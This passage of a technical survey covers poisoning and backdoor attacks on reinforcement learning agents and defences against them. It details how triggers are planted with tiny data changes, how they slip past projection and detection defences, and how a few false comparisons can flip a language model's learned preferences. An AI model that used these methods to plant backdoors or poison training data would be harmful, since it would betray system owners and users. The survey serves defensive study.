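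*Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (Maity and Mitra, 2025) presents a version of Q-learning for settings where each reward has probability c of being replaced by an arbitrary value. The agent keeps all past rewards for each state and action, and estimates their mean with a trimmed average to limit the influence of extreme values. It rejects any estimate outside a plausible range, and narrows that range as data accumulates. The error in the action-values shrinks as 1/√T, where T is the number of steps, until it reaches a level proportional to √c.

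Maity and Mitra also prove that an error of order √c is unavoidable, because they allow true rewards to occasionally be very large. Suppose an action gives a reward of 10 in 1% of trials and nothing otherwise. Its true average is 0.1, but if 1% of rewards may be false (c = 0.01), the agent can't distinguish those rewards from corrupted ones. If it ignores them, its estimate may be wrong by 0.1, which is √c. Their trimmed average takes c as an input, so the owner needs to estimate how much corruption to expect. The method also requires the transitions to be uncorrupted.

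A low total can also be the wrong thing to assume. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, point out that a large change at one state in every episode is enough to make the earlier bounds grow in proportion to T. A network with one vulnerable router would fit this description. They instead let the attacker control the transitions completely at L fixed steps of each episode. If those steps are consecutive and the agent knows which they are, the regret over T episodes is about

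H · √(T · (S·A)^(L+1)).

With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps per episode, each with a loss of at most 1, the regret bound over 10,000 episodes is about 20,000 if one step is vulnerable, out of a possible 100,000. With three vulnerable steps, the bound is 400,000, and it falls below the maximum possible regret only after more than 160,000 episodes. If the agent doesn't know which steps are vulnerable, a variant of the algorithm still works, but its regret bound grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T, where T is the number of episodes.

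### Inferring the true rewards behind a targeted attack

Some attackers want the agent to adopt a particular policy, and this goal can reveal the attack. In *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021) consider an attacker who knows the task and makes the smallest change to the rewards that leaves the target policy better than every alternative by a margin m. An undefended agent then learns the target policy.

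Suppose the true rewards are 0.3 for action A and 0.5 for action B, and the attacker wants A to appear better than B by a margin of m = 0.1. The smallest sufficient change raises A by 0.15 and lowers B by 0.15, so the agent sees 0.45 and 0.35. If the agent knows how the attacker works, a lead of exactly 0.1 is suspicious. The true rewards could be 0.45 − x for A and 0.35 + x for B, for any x of zero or more.

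The defence chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward over all these possibilities. If the agent chooses A more than half the time, a large enough x makes its expected reward arbitrarily low. If it chooses A at most half the time, the worst case is x = 0, and choosing each action half the time is best, with a guaranteed expected reward of 0.40. The agent also earns 0.40 on the true rewards, compared with 0.30 without the defence and 0.50 for the best policy. In larger tasks, finding the defence's policy is a linear optimization problem, and that policy's return on the true rewards is always at least as high as its return on the false ones.

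The agent usually doesn't know m, so it assumes an upper limit. If the limit is at least m and an attack took place, the defence works as well as if m were known. If the limit is too low, the agent treats the false rewards as true and adopts the attacker's policy. A very high limit avoids this, but the agent may give up reward for protection it doesn't need. If nobody had attacked and 0.45 and 0.35 were the true rewards, choosing at random would lower the agent's average reward from 0.45 to 0.40.

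In a four-state test, the attacker's target policy scored −0.42 on the true rewards, the defence scored 0.03 and the best policy scored 0.34, so the defence recovered about 59% of the loss. (The paper's caption swaps the target policy's true and false scores.) The defence also raised the score in tasks with 9 and 18 states whenever the limit was high enough.

The defence's weak point is its assumption that the attacker makes the smallest possible change to the rewards. It therefore looks for alternative policies that score below the target policy by exactly the same margin. When Banihashem and colleagues added random noise to the poisoned rewards, the defence missed some of these alternatives and its score fell. Accepting approximate matches helped with noise but could lower the score without it. An attacker could exploit the same weakness by using slightly different margins for different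 actions, which would require only a slightly larger change to the rewards.

Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, let the attacker change m from round to round. After each round, the attacker sees the defender's policy, the limit it chose and the probabilities it used to choose that limit. The defender sees the poisoned rewards before it acts and its true score afterwards. It learns which limit works best with EXP3, the bandit algorithm also used in PROTECTED. Its regret against the best fixed limit grows as √T.

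Knowing the form of the attack makes learning much faster. The nine-state task has 2⁹ = 512 policies but only 20 limits to try. When EXP3 chose directly among the policies, its regret grew almost linearly for most of a 10,000-round test. When it chose among the 20 limits, its regret levelled off far sooner.

Nika and colleagues also show that if the attacker can alternate between two methods of poisoning and the defender doesn't know which is in use, regret grows in proportion to T on some tasks. The defence, like PROTECTED, depends on true scores, which an owner might get from a trustworthy measurement such as audited monthly profit.

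### Repairing a policy before use

An owner may also be able to correct the damage after training. Xu, Qu and Rabinovich (2023), in *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker who alters the physics of the training environment, such as the friction of a surface, so the agent learns a policy that suits the wrong physics.

In this method, a group of agents train in similar environments and share a central server. The server uses meta-learning to train a general model of how actions change the environment's state. Before deployment, each agent downloads the model, adjusts it with a few episodes in the real environment, and uses simulated experience from the adjusted model to correct its policy. The owner doesn't have to know whether anyone attacked, because the procedure is the same either way.

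In a 5-by-5 grid world, poisoned agents recovered after two real episodes when half of the ten training environments had been poisoned. They also recovered, with a slight loss, when all ten had been. In CartPole, the attacker fixed the pole length at 0.5 during training, while the real poles measured between 0.1 and 0.9. Agents using the shared model came close to the maximum score of 500. Agents that built a model from their own few episodes scored lower, and those without a built-in planner did worse than if they had kept the poisoned policy.

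Xu and colleagues assume that the server is secure and that the deployment environment is clean. They also assume that the agent knows the true reward function, so their method corrects for false physics but not for false rewards. An owner with a single robot and no others to learn from can't use the method in this form.

### Learning from stored data

In offline learning, an attacker may have corrupted the dataset before its owner opens it, but the owner can still choose how to train on it. *COPA* (2022) divides the stored episodes into separate groups, trains one policy on each, and combines the policies by vote.

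Suppose there are 50 policies, each trained on a separate group of episodes, and in some state 30 vote for left and 20 for right. Each poisoned episode belongs to only one group, so it can change at most one vote. Four changed votes would still leave left ahead 26 to 24, which proves that no four poisoned episodes could have altered this decision. Five could produce a tie. The proof holds whatever the false episodes contain. However, each policy learns from only 2% of the data. Using more groups can increase the number of poisoned episodes the proof covers, but it produces weaker policies.

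*COPA* offers three ways of voting, two of which also count votes from recent time steps. For each, it certifies both single actions and a minimum total reward. Certifying the total reward is harder, as it is with false observations, because one changed action can alter the rest of the episode.

Other offline methods give no certificate but are designed to tolerate far more false data. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) corrupts 30% of the records in D4RL, a standard collection of robot data. Its method searches for network weights whose training error stays low when the weights change slightly, because weights fitted closely to false records are thought to lack this property. In the harder version of the test, the attacker uses a previously trained agent to find false states that make the recorded actions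 look as bad as possible. All false states stay within a set distance of the true ones, so the 30% isn't comparable with the 1% in the tests of Zhang and colleagues, where false rewards could be any size.

*Drift Q-Learning* (2026) replaces 20%, 30% or 40% of the actions with random ones as the data is collected. On a task where a robot arm moves a cube, the paper's method, DriftQL, had the highest success rate at all three levels. On a maze task for a four-legged robot, the older method ReBRAC did better at 20% and 30%, and DriftQL was best at 40%. Someone who doesn't know how much of the maze data is corrupted would therefore have no clear choice between them. If the robots actually carried out the random actions, the records are accurate, and the test measures tolerance of poor behaviour more than tolerance of false data.

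Many agents learn first from stored data and then keep learning while in use, so an attacker can corrupt the data at either stage. *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* (2025) tests this case with a separate corruption rate for each stage. In its mixed attack, the stored data contains false next states, and the live data contains false next states and rewards.

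### False preferences in language model training

Developers of language models often can't write down a reward function for a good answer, so they ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a reward model to predict the preferences, and use its output as the reward. Anyone who contributes comparisons can therefore influence what the language model learns. Maity and Mitra give this kind of training as one reason to study false rewards, since human feedback can be biased or malicious. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier case where a small group of Twitter users taught a chatbot to make misogynistic and racist remarks.

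The two-action example also applies directly to comparisons between answers. Suppose 60% of honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If a share c of all comparisons is false and always favours B, the recorded share favouring A is 0.6·(1 − c), which drops below half once c exceeds one sixth. Trimming extreme values can't help, because a comparison has only two possible results and a false one looks like an honest minority opinion. A defence has to use other information, such as who submitted the comparison and how that person rated answers whose quality is already known.

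An attacker who cares about only one subject needs far fewer false comparisons. If a dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains 200 on that subject, replacing 34 of them, or 0.034% of the dataset, is enough to reverse a 60–40 preference. The reward model also learns from the other comparisons, which may weaken the effect. But most guarantees for learning from corrupted data assume only a limit on the overall share of false data, which does little to restrict the share on any one subject.

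## Triggers planted in training and activated later

An attacker who tampers with training can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour activated by a chosen signal called the trigger. The robot at the junction might always turn left to its dock unless there is a yellow sticker on the wall. The attacker can then choose when to cause harm, perhaps months after the owner has put the robot to use.

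Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, expect the main victims to be people who download a trained policy because they can't afford to train one. Their paper includes a small task in which a trigger does lasting damage in a single step. Moving left earns nothing at first and then 1 point at every later step, for a discounted total of 99 points when γ = 0.99. Moving right earns 1 point immediately and nothing afterwards. A trigger that makes the agent move right once therefore loses the agent 98 points, even though its immediate reward is higher than usual.

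### How little the attacker has to change

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues showed in *TrojDRL* (2020) that backdoors work on agents trained with the A3C algorithm in five Atari games. The trigger was a small grey square in a corner of the screen. Their strong attacker, such as a cloud provider that runs the training, can change observations, actions and rewards. Their weak attacker can change only observations and rewards, for example by hacking the simulator.

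Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough to make the agent choose a particular action at least 99% of the time when the trigger square was visible. Backdoors that made the agent act randomly required altering 80,000 to 320,000 states. In Breakout, backdoored agents lost a life after an average of 24 to 32 steps with the trigger on screen, compared with 822 for a normal agent. Without the trigger, backdoored agents scored as well as normal ones.

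*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) assumes an attacker who has broken into the computer that trains the agent. This attacker sees each finished episode before the agent learns from it and changes some of the observations and rewards, but not the actions. In six tasks, including simulated driving, Bitcoin trading and two Atari games, the PPO agents always took the attacker's chosen action when the trigger was present. Their average return without the trigger was at least 96.5% of an unpoisoned agent's. In Breakout, the attack altered about one observation in 100,000. In a highway-merging task, SleeperNets always succeeded, while a version of TrojDRL that also left the actions unchanged succeeded 57% of the time.

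Rathbun and colleagues also prove that, if the trigger never occurs naturally, the best policy for the poisoned training task is also the best policy for the clean task, and always takes the attacker's chosen action when the trigger appears. A better learning algorithm offers no protection, because it learns both behaviours more reliably. The attack's changes to the rewards can be very large, so a filter for extreme rewards might catch some versions. Rathbun and colleagues also recommend isolating the training system.

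### Why other defences miss a backdoor

Training penalties and certificates cover perturbations inside the ε-ball, but a trigger can lie far outside it. In Bharti and colleagues' version of Breakout, the trigger is a 6-by-6-pixel square, which covers 36 of the 7,056 pixels in a frame, but each pixel can change by much more than the usual ε of 1/255. In their version of Boxing, where the agent reads the game's memory instead of the screen, the trigger changes one unused byte from 0 to 255.

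Ordinary tests don't help either, because the agent's returns are normal until the trigger appears. Even if the trigger appeared by chance in one episode out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 episodes would miss it about 90% of the time. The regret bounds for learning from corrupted data also don't rule out a backdoor, because a well-made one barely lowers the agent's return on the true task.

A detector trained on poisoned data may also treat the trigger as normal. For example, if the training data for Villanueva and colleagues' density detector included a few triggered transitions, the detector could accept similar ones in deployment. To train the detector, the owner needs records from an environment the attacker hasn't touched.

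Kiourti and colleagues tried two defences designed for image classifiers. Activation clustering groups training examples by the network's internal activity, in the hope that poisoned examples form a separate group. No such group appeared when 0.025% of the data was poisoned. Neural Cleanse looks for a small patch that forces the network to give a particular output. It found a close copy of a trigger that forced one target action in a Breakout agent, but failed when the trigger made the agent act randomly.

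### Projecting observations onto normal variation

Bharti and colleagues leave the policy unchanged and clean its input:

1. Run the policy for n episodes in an environment without triggers, and keep one observation from each as a list of D numbers.
2. Calculate the covariance matrix of these observations. Its eigenvectors are the directions in which the observations vary, and its eigenvalues measure how much they vary in each.
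3. Keep the d directions with more than negligible variation. Together they form the safe subspace.
4. In deployment, replace each observation with the nearest point in the safe subspace before the policy sees it.

Suppose a robot has three sensors. In clean runs, the first two always agree and the third always reads 0. A trigger that changes (3, 3, 0) to (3, 3, 255) disappears, because projection restores (3, 3, 0). A trigger that adds 2 to the second reading gives (3, 5, 0), which projection turns into (4, 4, 0), so part of the change remains. A trigger that adds 1 to each of the first two readings gives (4, 4, 0), which projection doesn't alter.

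The guarantee assumes that the trigger lies entirely outside the safe subspace, as in the case of (3, 3, 255), and that the policy is optimal without it. With rewards between 0 and 1, the return lost is then at most

L / (1 − γ)² · √(sum of the discarded eigenvalues) + m,

where L limits how quickly the policy's action probabilities can change with its input. The margin m comes from estimating the subspace from limited data. The attacker may choose when to show the trigger, and which one, in response to everything that has happened so far, so the defender doesn't need to know when the attack will come.

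The number of clean episodes needed grows as D / ((1 − γ)⁴·m²). For Breakout, where D is 28,224, this is about 28 billion before other factors, with γ = 0.99 and a margin m of 10 points out of 100. Bharti and colleagues used far fewer in their experiments, up to 24 clean samples in Boxing and up to 36,864 in Breakout. With enough samples, the policies regained their normal scores while the trigger was active. Breakout needs so many because its safe subspace has about 20,000 dimensions, and n observations can span at most n dimensions.

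Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space*, defeated this defence with a trigger that looks like part of the game. In Breakout, where the player knocks tiles out of a wall, their trigger was a missing tile that the rules would never allow in practice. Tiles often go missing in normal play, so the trigger lies within the safe subspace and the projection keeps it. The agent's score didn't recover with more clean data, and changing the number of dimensions made little difference. Computing the projection also took several days, longer than training the agent.

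*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies projection to agents that control mobile phone networks, and adds an alarm that goes off when projection removes an unusually large part of an observation. That part has length 1.4 for (3, 5, 0) and 0 for the trigger that adds 1 to both readings, so the alarm misses any trigger that projection leaves in place. The attack in *Toward Subspace-Perturbed Trajectory-Aware Backdoor Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning* hides its triggers in the input directions to which the agent is least sensitive, and succeeded almost every time in 12 Atari games. Projection should remove such a trigger only if clean observations don't vary in those directions.

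### Searching for the trigger and retraining

Another approach is to find the trigger before deployment. *PolicyCleanse* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2022) does this for two-player games between simulated robots, where the trigger is a series of moves by the opponent. It freezes the suspect agent and trains an opponent whose reward is the negative of the agent's. The opponent acts for 10 or 40 steps, depending on the game, and then does nothing for 50. If the agent's reward collapses during those 50 steps, the opponent's moves count as a trigger.

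The method correctly classified all 50 backdoored and 50 clean agents tested for each game when the search ran from many random starting conditions. Within 2,000 training rounds, the success rate per starting condition was as low as 11.6% for four-legged robots and 36.6% for humanoids. Guo and colleagues report that three starting conditions were sufficient, but at a rate of 11.6%, three independent searches would find a trigger only 31% of the time, and 25 searches would be needed for a 95% chance. A search of 2,500 rounds takes about six hours on one graphics processor.

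To repair the agent, Guo and colleagues replace its bad actions in the triggered episodes with better ones, then retrain it to imitate a mixture of the corrected episodes and normal ones. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to adaptive attackers, but argue that evading it would make the backdoor less effective and easier to notice. A backdoor that causes harm slowly might also escape a 50-step test.

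*BIRD* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023) covers triggers in observations as well as in an opponent's moves. An agent trained on poisoned rewards learns that triggered states are valuable, so BIRD looks for a small, compact change to the observation that raises the agent's value estimate. It then adds this change to the observations in a clean environment and measures the true return. If the return falls by at least 90% of the largest possible difference, BIRD classifies the policy as backdoored.

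Chen and colleagues tested it on five backdoored and five clean policies in each of nine settings. They report the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score was 1.0 for one team of cooperating agents and 0.909 in the Atari game Qbert, which means it found all five backdoors with one false alarm. In You Shall Not Pass, where one robot tries to run past another, the score was 0.667. Finding three of the five backdoors and wrongly flagging one clean policy would give this score.

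To repair the policy, BIRD resets the 10 to 30 neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger, then retrains the policy on true rewards with the trigger sometimes present. A penalty keeps its behaviour on clean observations close to the original. The table gives the return, or the win rate for You Shall Not Pass, first without the trigger and then with it. Fine-tuning means further training in a clean environment.

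| Task | No repair | Projection | Fine-tuning | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 / 8 | 142 / 140 | 317 / 11 | 320 / 269 |
| Space Invaders | 610 / 19 | 238 / 325 | 614 / 21 | 529 / 543 |
| Qbert | 13,488 / 150 | 4,941 / 6,180 | 13,151 / 173 | 13,389 / 12,694 |
| Seaquest | 1,719 / 146 | 932 / 853 | 1,785 / 159 | 1,741 / 1,686 |
| You Shall Not Pass | 53% / 17% | – | 54% / 18% | 48% / 47% |

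Fine-tuning is nearly useless because the trigger never appears in the clean environment, so nothing corrects the agent's response to it. Projection helps, but it did much worse here than in the tests by Bharti and colleagues. In Breakout, it lowers the return by 156 points without the trigger and raises it by 132 with the trigger, so it improves the average return only if the trigger appears in more than 54% of episodes. Chen and colleagues suspect that projection distorts clean observations too. BIRD came close to the original performance on every task in the table, with a small loss in Space Invaders and You Shall Not Pass.

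Resetting the neurons was essential. Without it, the retrained Qbert agent had a return of 0 when the real trigger appeared, because the recovered trigger is only an approximation. Resetting still worked against an attacker who knew about this step and kept the network's weights small to avoid conspicuous neurons. A more serious problem is that BIRD relies on the value network that comes with the policy, and an attacker could supply a harmless one instead. Chen and colleagues discuss this case as a harder version of the task.

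### Looking for the trigger while the agent runs

Vyas and colleagues try to detect triggers from neuron activations in the policy network, which should be unusual when a trigger is present even if the trigger looks ordinary on the screen. Their agent crosses a grid while avoiding lava, and the trigger is a cross-shaped arrangement of lava squares. They recorded the activations of 64 neurons over 10,000 clean episodes and noted the range between the 2nd and 98th percentiles for each neuron. The detector raises an alarm if too many activations fall outside these ranges.

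It caught 92% of episodes with the trigger and raised false alarms in 3% of normal ones. If 1% of episodes contained the trigger, about 24% of its alarms would be real. These rates come from the best of nine sets of ranges and 80 alarm thresholds on one backdoored agent, so they may be optimistic for an unknown backdoor. They also apply to whole episodes, but an alarm helps only if it comes before the agent steps into the lava.

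PolicyGuard (Guo and Huang, 2026) scores each step separately, using a statistical model's uncertainty about the agent's behaviour. Across seven games, its average AUROC was about 0.86 both for triggers in observations and for triggers in an opponent's moves. A randomly chosen triggered step was therefore scored as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one about 86% of the time. An agent takes hundreds of steps per episode, so a threshold low enough to catch most triggered steps would probably cause frequent false alarms.

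*BehaviorGuard* (2026) monitors the agent's action probabilities for drift, much as AD3 monitors its actions for unusual sequences. *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) uses Monte Carlo planning, which simulates many possible futures, and needs neither the policy's weights nor clean data. It could therefore protect an owner who can run the policy but not inspect it.

### Backdoors added after training

Newer attacks also make the assumptions behind trigger search less reliable. BIRD assumes one backdoor per policy, but *UNIDOOR* (2025) can plant several, during initial or later training. When planting a single backdoor, it outscored rival attacks, including TrojDRL, on a combined measure of attack success and normal performance in 11 of 13 test scenarios.

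*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) presents two attacks that need less access than TrojDRL. TrojanentRL hides the backdoor in a component of the training software. InfrectroRL inserts it into the finished model when someone obtains or packages it. InfrectroRL evaded two leading defences, including SHINE, which identifies trigger features and retrains the policy.

An attacker who edits a finished model doesn't have to falsify any rewards, so checking the training data would not detect the attack. The edited model may also lack the inflated value estimates that a search like BIRD's follows. An owner who trusts the original developer can at least detect any later change to the weights by comparing the file's cryptographic checksum with one published when training ended.

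## Defences that cover both training and deployment

Some attacks affect both training and deployment. A backdoor is planted during training and triggered during deployment, and if an agent keeps learning after deployment, false observations can corrupt both its actions and what it learns. Most defences protect only one phase, so an owner who expects attacks in either needs a method that covers both or a combination of methods.

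### Two policies and a master

Havens and colleagues designed the Meta-Learned Advantage Hierarchy (MLAH) for an agent that learns while an attacker falsifies its observations in some periods but not others. MLAH trains one policy for normal periods and another for attacked periods, because a single policy would have to learn from a mixture of true and false observations. A third network, the master, chooses which policy acts.

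The master doesn't see the observations. Its only input is the recent advantage under each policy, which measures whether things went better or worse than that policy's value estimate predicted. For a single step, this is

A = r + γ·V(s′) − V(s).

Suppose the robot at the junction has learned that its position is worth 6.2. If it turns left, loses 1 point and reaches a state worth 8, the advantage is A = −1 + 0.9·8 − 6.2 = 0, as expected. If a mirrored camera image makes it turn right into the wall, A = −2 − 6.2 = −8.2. Large negative advantages suggest that the normal policy is acting on false observations.

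Training repeats these steps:

1. Calculate the recent advantages for both policies, let the master choose a policy, and take that policy's action. Continue for a fixed number of time steps.
2. Update each policy with PPO, using only the experience collected while it was in control.
3. Update the master on all the experience, so that it learns which choices lead to more reward.

The owner can first train the normal policy in a clean environment. The other policy usually has to start from random weights, because nobody can simulate an unknown attack.

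Havens and colleagues argue that this signal is harder to manipulate than a comparison between predicted and received frames. An attacker can show a plausible series of false frames, but the agent will still earn less than it expected. However, the master can react only after the agent has lost some reward, which in the junction example means after the robot has hit the wall. The master also needs true rewards, so an attacker who could falsify them might hide the attack or make the master switch at the wrong time.

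### How separate policies change the value estimates

Let V₀ be the agent's expected return if nobody ever attacks, and V₁ its expected return under constant attack. In the on/off Markov chain described earlier, where m is the chance that a normal step follows another and n the chance that an attack stops, the long-run share of attacked steps is (1 − m)/(1 − m + n). A single policy has one value estimate for both conditions, which settles at their average. It is lower than V₀ by

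(1 − m)(V₀ − V₁) / (1 − m + n).

With separate policies, the estimate for the normal policy covers only steps that start in normal conditions. The next step is normal with probability m and attacked with probability 1 − m, so the estimate is m·V₀ + (1 − m)·V₁. This is lower than V₀ by

(1 − m)(V₀ − V₁).

Havens and colleagues call these shortfalls the bias. For m = 0.995 and n = 0.005, the bias is 0.5 times the difference between V₀ and V₁ with one policy and 0.005 times that difference with two. If V₀ is 100 and V₁ is 20, the estimate is 60 with one policy and 99.6 with two. Separate policies have a smaller bias whenever n < m, and the biases are equal at m = n = 0.5.

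The second formula is too optimistic because it counts only attacks that start on the next step. With γ = 0.99, rewards over roughly the next 100 steps matter, and an attack could start at any of them. If the reward per step depends only on whether an attack is active, about 25% of the normal policy's discounted future is under attack in the example. The bias is then 0.25 times the difference, which is half the single policy's bias rather than a hundredth of it.

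### Results with and without a perfect master

In the main tests, Havens and colleagues told the master when attacks occurred. The attacker added random noise, sometimes shifted in one direction, to the observations, but did not aim it at the policy or change the rewards. The table gives returns as a fraction of PPO's return without attacks.

| Attacks during training | Test condition | PPO | MLAH, master told |
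|---|---|---|---|
| Long blocks (m = 0.995, n = 0.005) | Under attack | 0.238 | 0.553 |
| Long blocks | No attack | 0.471 | 0.990 |
| Rapid alternation (m = n = 0.5) | Under attack | 0.749 | 0.764 |
| Rapid alternation | No attack | 0.787 | 0.948 |

The attack-free tests measure how much attacks during training damaged the agent's normal behaviour. MLAH's return was 0.990, as expected of a normal policy that never had to learn from an attacked step. Its return under attack after long blocks is less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.242. Under rapid alternation, the formulas predict no difference between the methods, yet MLAH did better in the attack-free tests. Havens and colleagues suggest that the simple task or attacker may explain this.

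In Hopper, MLAH had much higher returns between attacks, but the single PPO policy handled the attacks better, possibly because MLAH's second policy learns only from attacked steps and so has less experience. In a task where a car has to build up speed to climb a hill, PPO's return was about 95 without an attack and 5 under attack, and it averaged about 30. Havens and colleagues say their formula predicts this average. But with their fixed schedule, in which a third of the steps are attacked, the formula gives 95 − 90/3 = 65. Either this task used a different schedule or the attacks did more lasting damage than the formula allows for.

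Havens and colleagues also tested a master that had to infer the attacks itself, on a pendulum-balancing task. Both policies started with random weights. After an initial learning period, the master almost always used one policy during attacks and the other between them. The paper doesn't compare the returns with those of the informed master. Learning could be unstable, because the master needs accurate value estimates to choose well, and the policies can't learn accurate values until the master chooses well. The outcome depended on whether the normal policy had been trained beforehand and on how much harm the attack did, since a mild attack barely changes the advantages.

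### Learning through a partial attack

A single policy can sometimes adapt too. In *Whatever Does Not Kill Deep Reinforcement Learning, Makes It Stronger*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) trained DQN agents on Breakout and Pong until their scores had nearly levelled off, then kept training them while perturbing each new observation with probability p. The attacker knew the network's weights but could not change the score. It used the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.004, about one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

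The agents' returns fell and then recovered when p was 0.2 or 0.4, but didn't recover during the experiment when p was 0.8 or 1. Behzadan and Munir think recovery starts once the replay buffer contains enough perturbed observations. Suppose the buffer holds 100,000 transitions and p is 0.4. 10,000 steps into the attack, only 4% of the buffer is perturbed, so the agent trains mostly on clean examples while acting on many perturbed observations. After 100,000 steps, the share reaches 40% and the training data matches what the agent now sees.

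The recovered agents played almost as well as the original agent once the attack stopped. They also did better than the original when the attacker perturbed every observation in deployment. This result is more encouraging than the one for PPO in Hopper, where an agent barely learned to walk when attacks covered half of its training. This may be because the DQN agents could already play well before the attack began.

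Recovery also depended on how the agents explored. Some occasionally took random actions, and others used a NoisyNet, which adds noise to the network's weights. The NoisyNet agents recovered in fewer steps, but their returns initially fell further and they were less resistant to the later attack. Both phases used the same attack method and budget, so the experiment doesn't test whether the resistance extends to other attacks. It also doesn't test false rewards.

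### Corrupted data followed by false observations

*Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption* divides earlier research on robust offline learning into methods that learn from clean data and face attacks in deployment, and methods that learn from corrupted data and are tested in a clean environment. The paper's method, RPEX (2025), belongs to the second group. Even during live training, the agent's interaction with the environment is clean, and only the recorded copy of that interaction is corrupted.

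Xu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Data Corruption in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Sequence Modeling*, tested agents against corruption during both training and deployment. Their method, the Robust Decision Transformer (RDT), builds on the Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action in the recorded data from the recent states and actions and the total reward still to be earned. The Decision Transformer doesn't learn action-values, so one false reward can't spread from state to state through the learning targets.

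RDT adds three protections. It randomly removes parts of the network's internal representation during training, so that the policy doesn't depend too heavily on any one feature. It weights each record by e^(−βδ²), where δ is the record's prediction error, because false records tend to be harder to predict. With β = 1, an error of 0.5 gives a weight of 0.78 and an error of 2 gives 0.02. Halfway through training, it starts using its own predictions in place of actions or rewards that have unusually large errors.

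Xu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the records in nine small datasets. Under random corruption of states, actions or rewards, RDT's normalized score averaged 57.8, compared with 45.1 for the plain Decision Transformer and 29.3 for RIQL, a method designed for corrupted data. When the corruption was designed to do harm, RDT averaged 54.3, the Decision Transformer 41.7 and RIQL 30.1.

They then trained agents on data with random corruption in all three elements and perturbed the observations during deployment. RDT's performance stayed fairly stable up to the largest perturbation, while the Decision Transformer and RIQL got much worse. RORL, a leading offline defence against false observations, failed on these tasks because its training data was corrupted.

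The deployment attacks were weak, however. One was random noise, and the other tried 50 random perturbations and kept the one that most changed the action of a separate, previously trained policy, so it wasn't aimed at RDT itself. A learned attacker might do far more damage. RDT also needs some knowledge of the corruption. In the tests with one corrupted element, Xu and colleagues turned on action correction only for false actions and reward correction only for false rewards. An owner facing an unknown attack wouldn't know which to turn on.

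### Why defences for different stages can conflict

RORL's failure suggests that a deployment defence may not work on top of every training process. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024) studied this problem for classifiers in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*. They tested the common rule that two defences will work together if they act at different stages, such as cleaning the data and changing the training objective. The rule had a balanced accuracy of 40% on eight combinations from earlier research and 36% on 30 new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

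Duddu and colleagues say defences conflict when a later one removes something an earlier one relies on, or overwrites the earlier one's changes. For example, some owners watermark a model by planting a harmless backdoor, which later adversarial training can erase. A rule that checks for these two problems reached 90% and 86% on the same combinations. Duddu and colleagues also cite work that successfully combined defences against poisoning and false inputs by optimizing them together rather than adding one to the other.

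Reinforcement learning has similar conflicts. RIQL limits the influence of extreme errors when it learns action-values, but the RPEX paper found that RIQL's policies gave more probability to rare, extreme actions than policies from the older method that RIQL improves on. This does little harm while the agent always takes its most probable action, but when it starts exploring in the real environment, it samples the poor actions too. RPEX has the existing policy and a new one each propose an action, and reduces the chance of choosing an action that is both worse than average and improbable under the policy that proposed it. This raised performance by about 13.6%.

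### Steady policies and false rewards

Training penalties such as SA-Reg make a policy's actions steady whether or not they are good. If an attacker rewards the robot during training for hitting the wall, the penalty makes it hit the wall more reliably. A certificate could then prove that no small sensor error would make it turn left.

False rewards can also leave the robot least protected where a mistake does the most harm. RADIAL's penalty depends on the difference in value between actions, which is 8.2 at the junction. If an attacker makes left and right appear equally good, the penalty there drops to almost nothing.

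The two defences work together only if the one used in training preserves the order of the actions wherever that order matters. If the true difference is 8.2, left still looks better as long as each estimate is wrong by less than 4.1. A filter for corrupted data must also not discard the false observations and bad episodes that the defender deliberately produces in adversarial training. The defender can prevent this by recording the artificial perturbations and filtering only the underlying data.

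Removing a backdoor may undo a policy's resistance to small perturbations, because a repair like BIRD's resets neurons and retrains the policy. The owner would need to keep the steadiness penalty during the repair, then retest the policy against both backdoors and perturbations.

A set of policies doesn't automatically solve these problems. PROTECTED starts each new policy as a copy of the previous one, so a backdoor in the first could pass to all the others. Switching between policies helps only if at least one is free of the backdoor and the rewards used to compare them are true.

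### Detectors trained on tainted data

Poisoned records can make a detector miss other attacks as well as backdoor triggers. Suppose normal prediction errors never exceed 1, and the owner sets the alarm threshold just above the largest error on record. A few poisoned records with errors of 3 would raise the threshold to just above 3, and the detector would then miss any later attack whose errors stay below that level.

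*Defense against Joint Poisoning and Evasion Attacks* (Abdeen, Roy and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem in a power grid, where an attacker sends false commands to equipment such as solar panels. The detector predicts the correct command from local measurements and raises an alarm if the received command differs from the prediction by more than a threshold. This works much like visual foresight, although the system isn't a reinforcement learning agent.

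The detector learns from 1,000 past records, some of them poisoned, and 200 trusted records whose commands are labelled normal or attacked. It fits the prediction model with a loss that limits the influence of large errors. It then uses the trusted records to choose that limit and the alarm threshold, refitting the model after each adjustment. The comparison method fits the model by ordinary least squares and uses the trusted records only to set the threshold.

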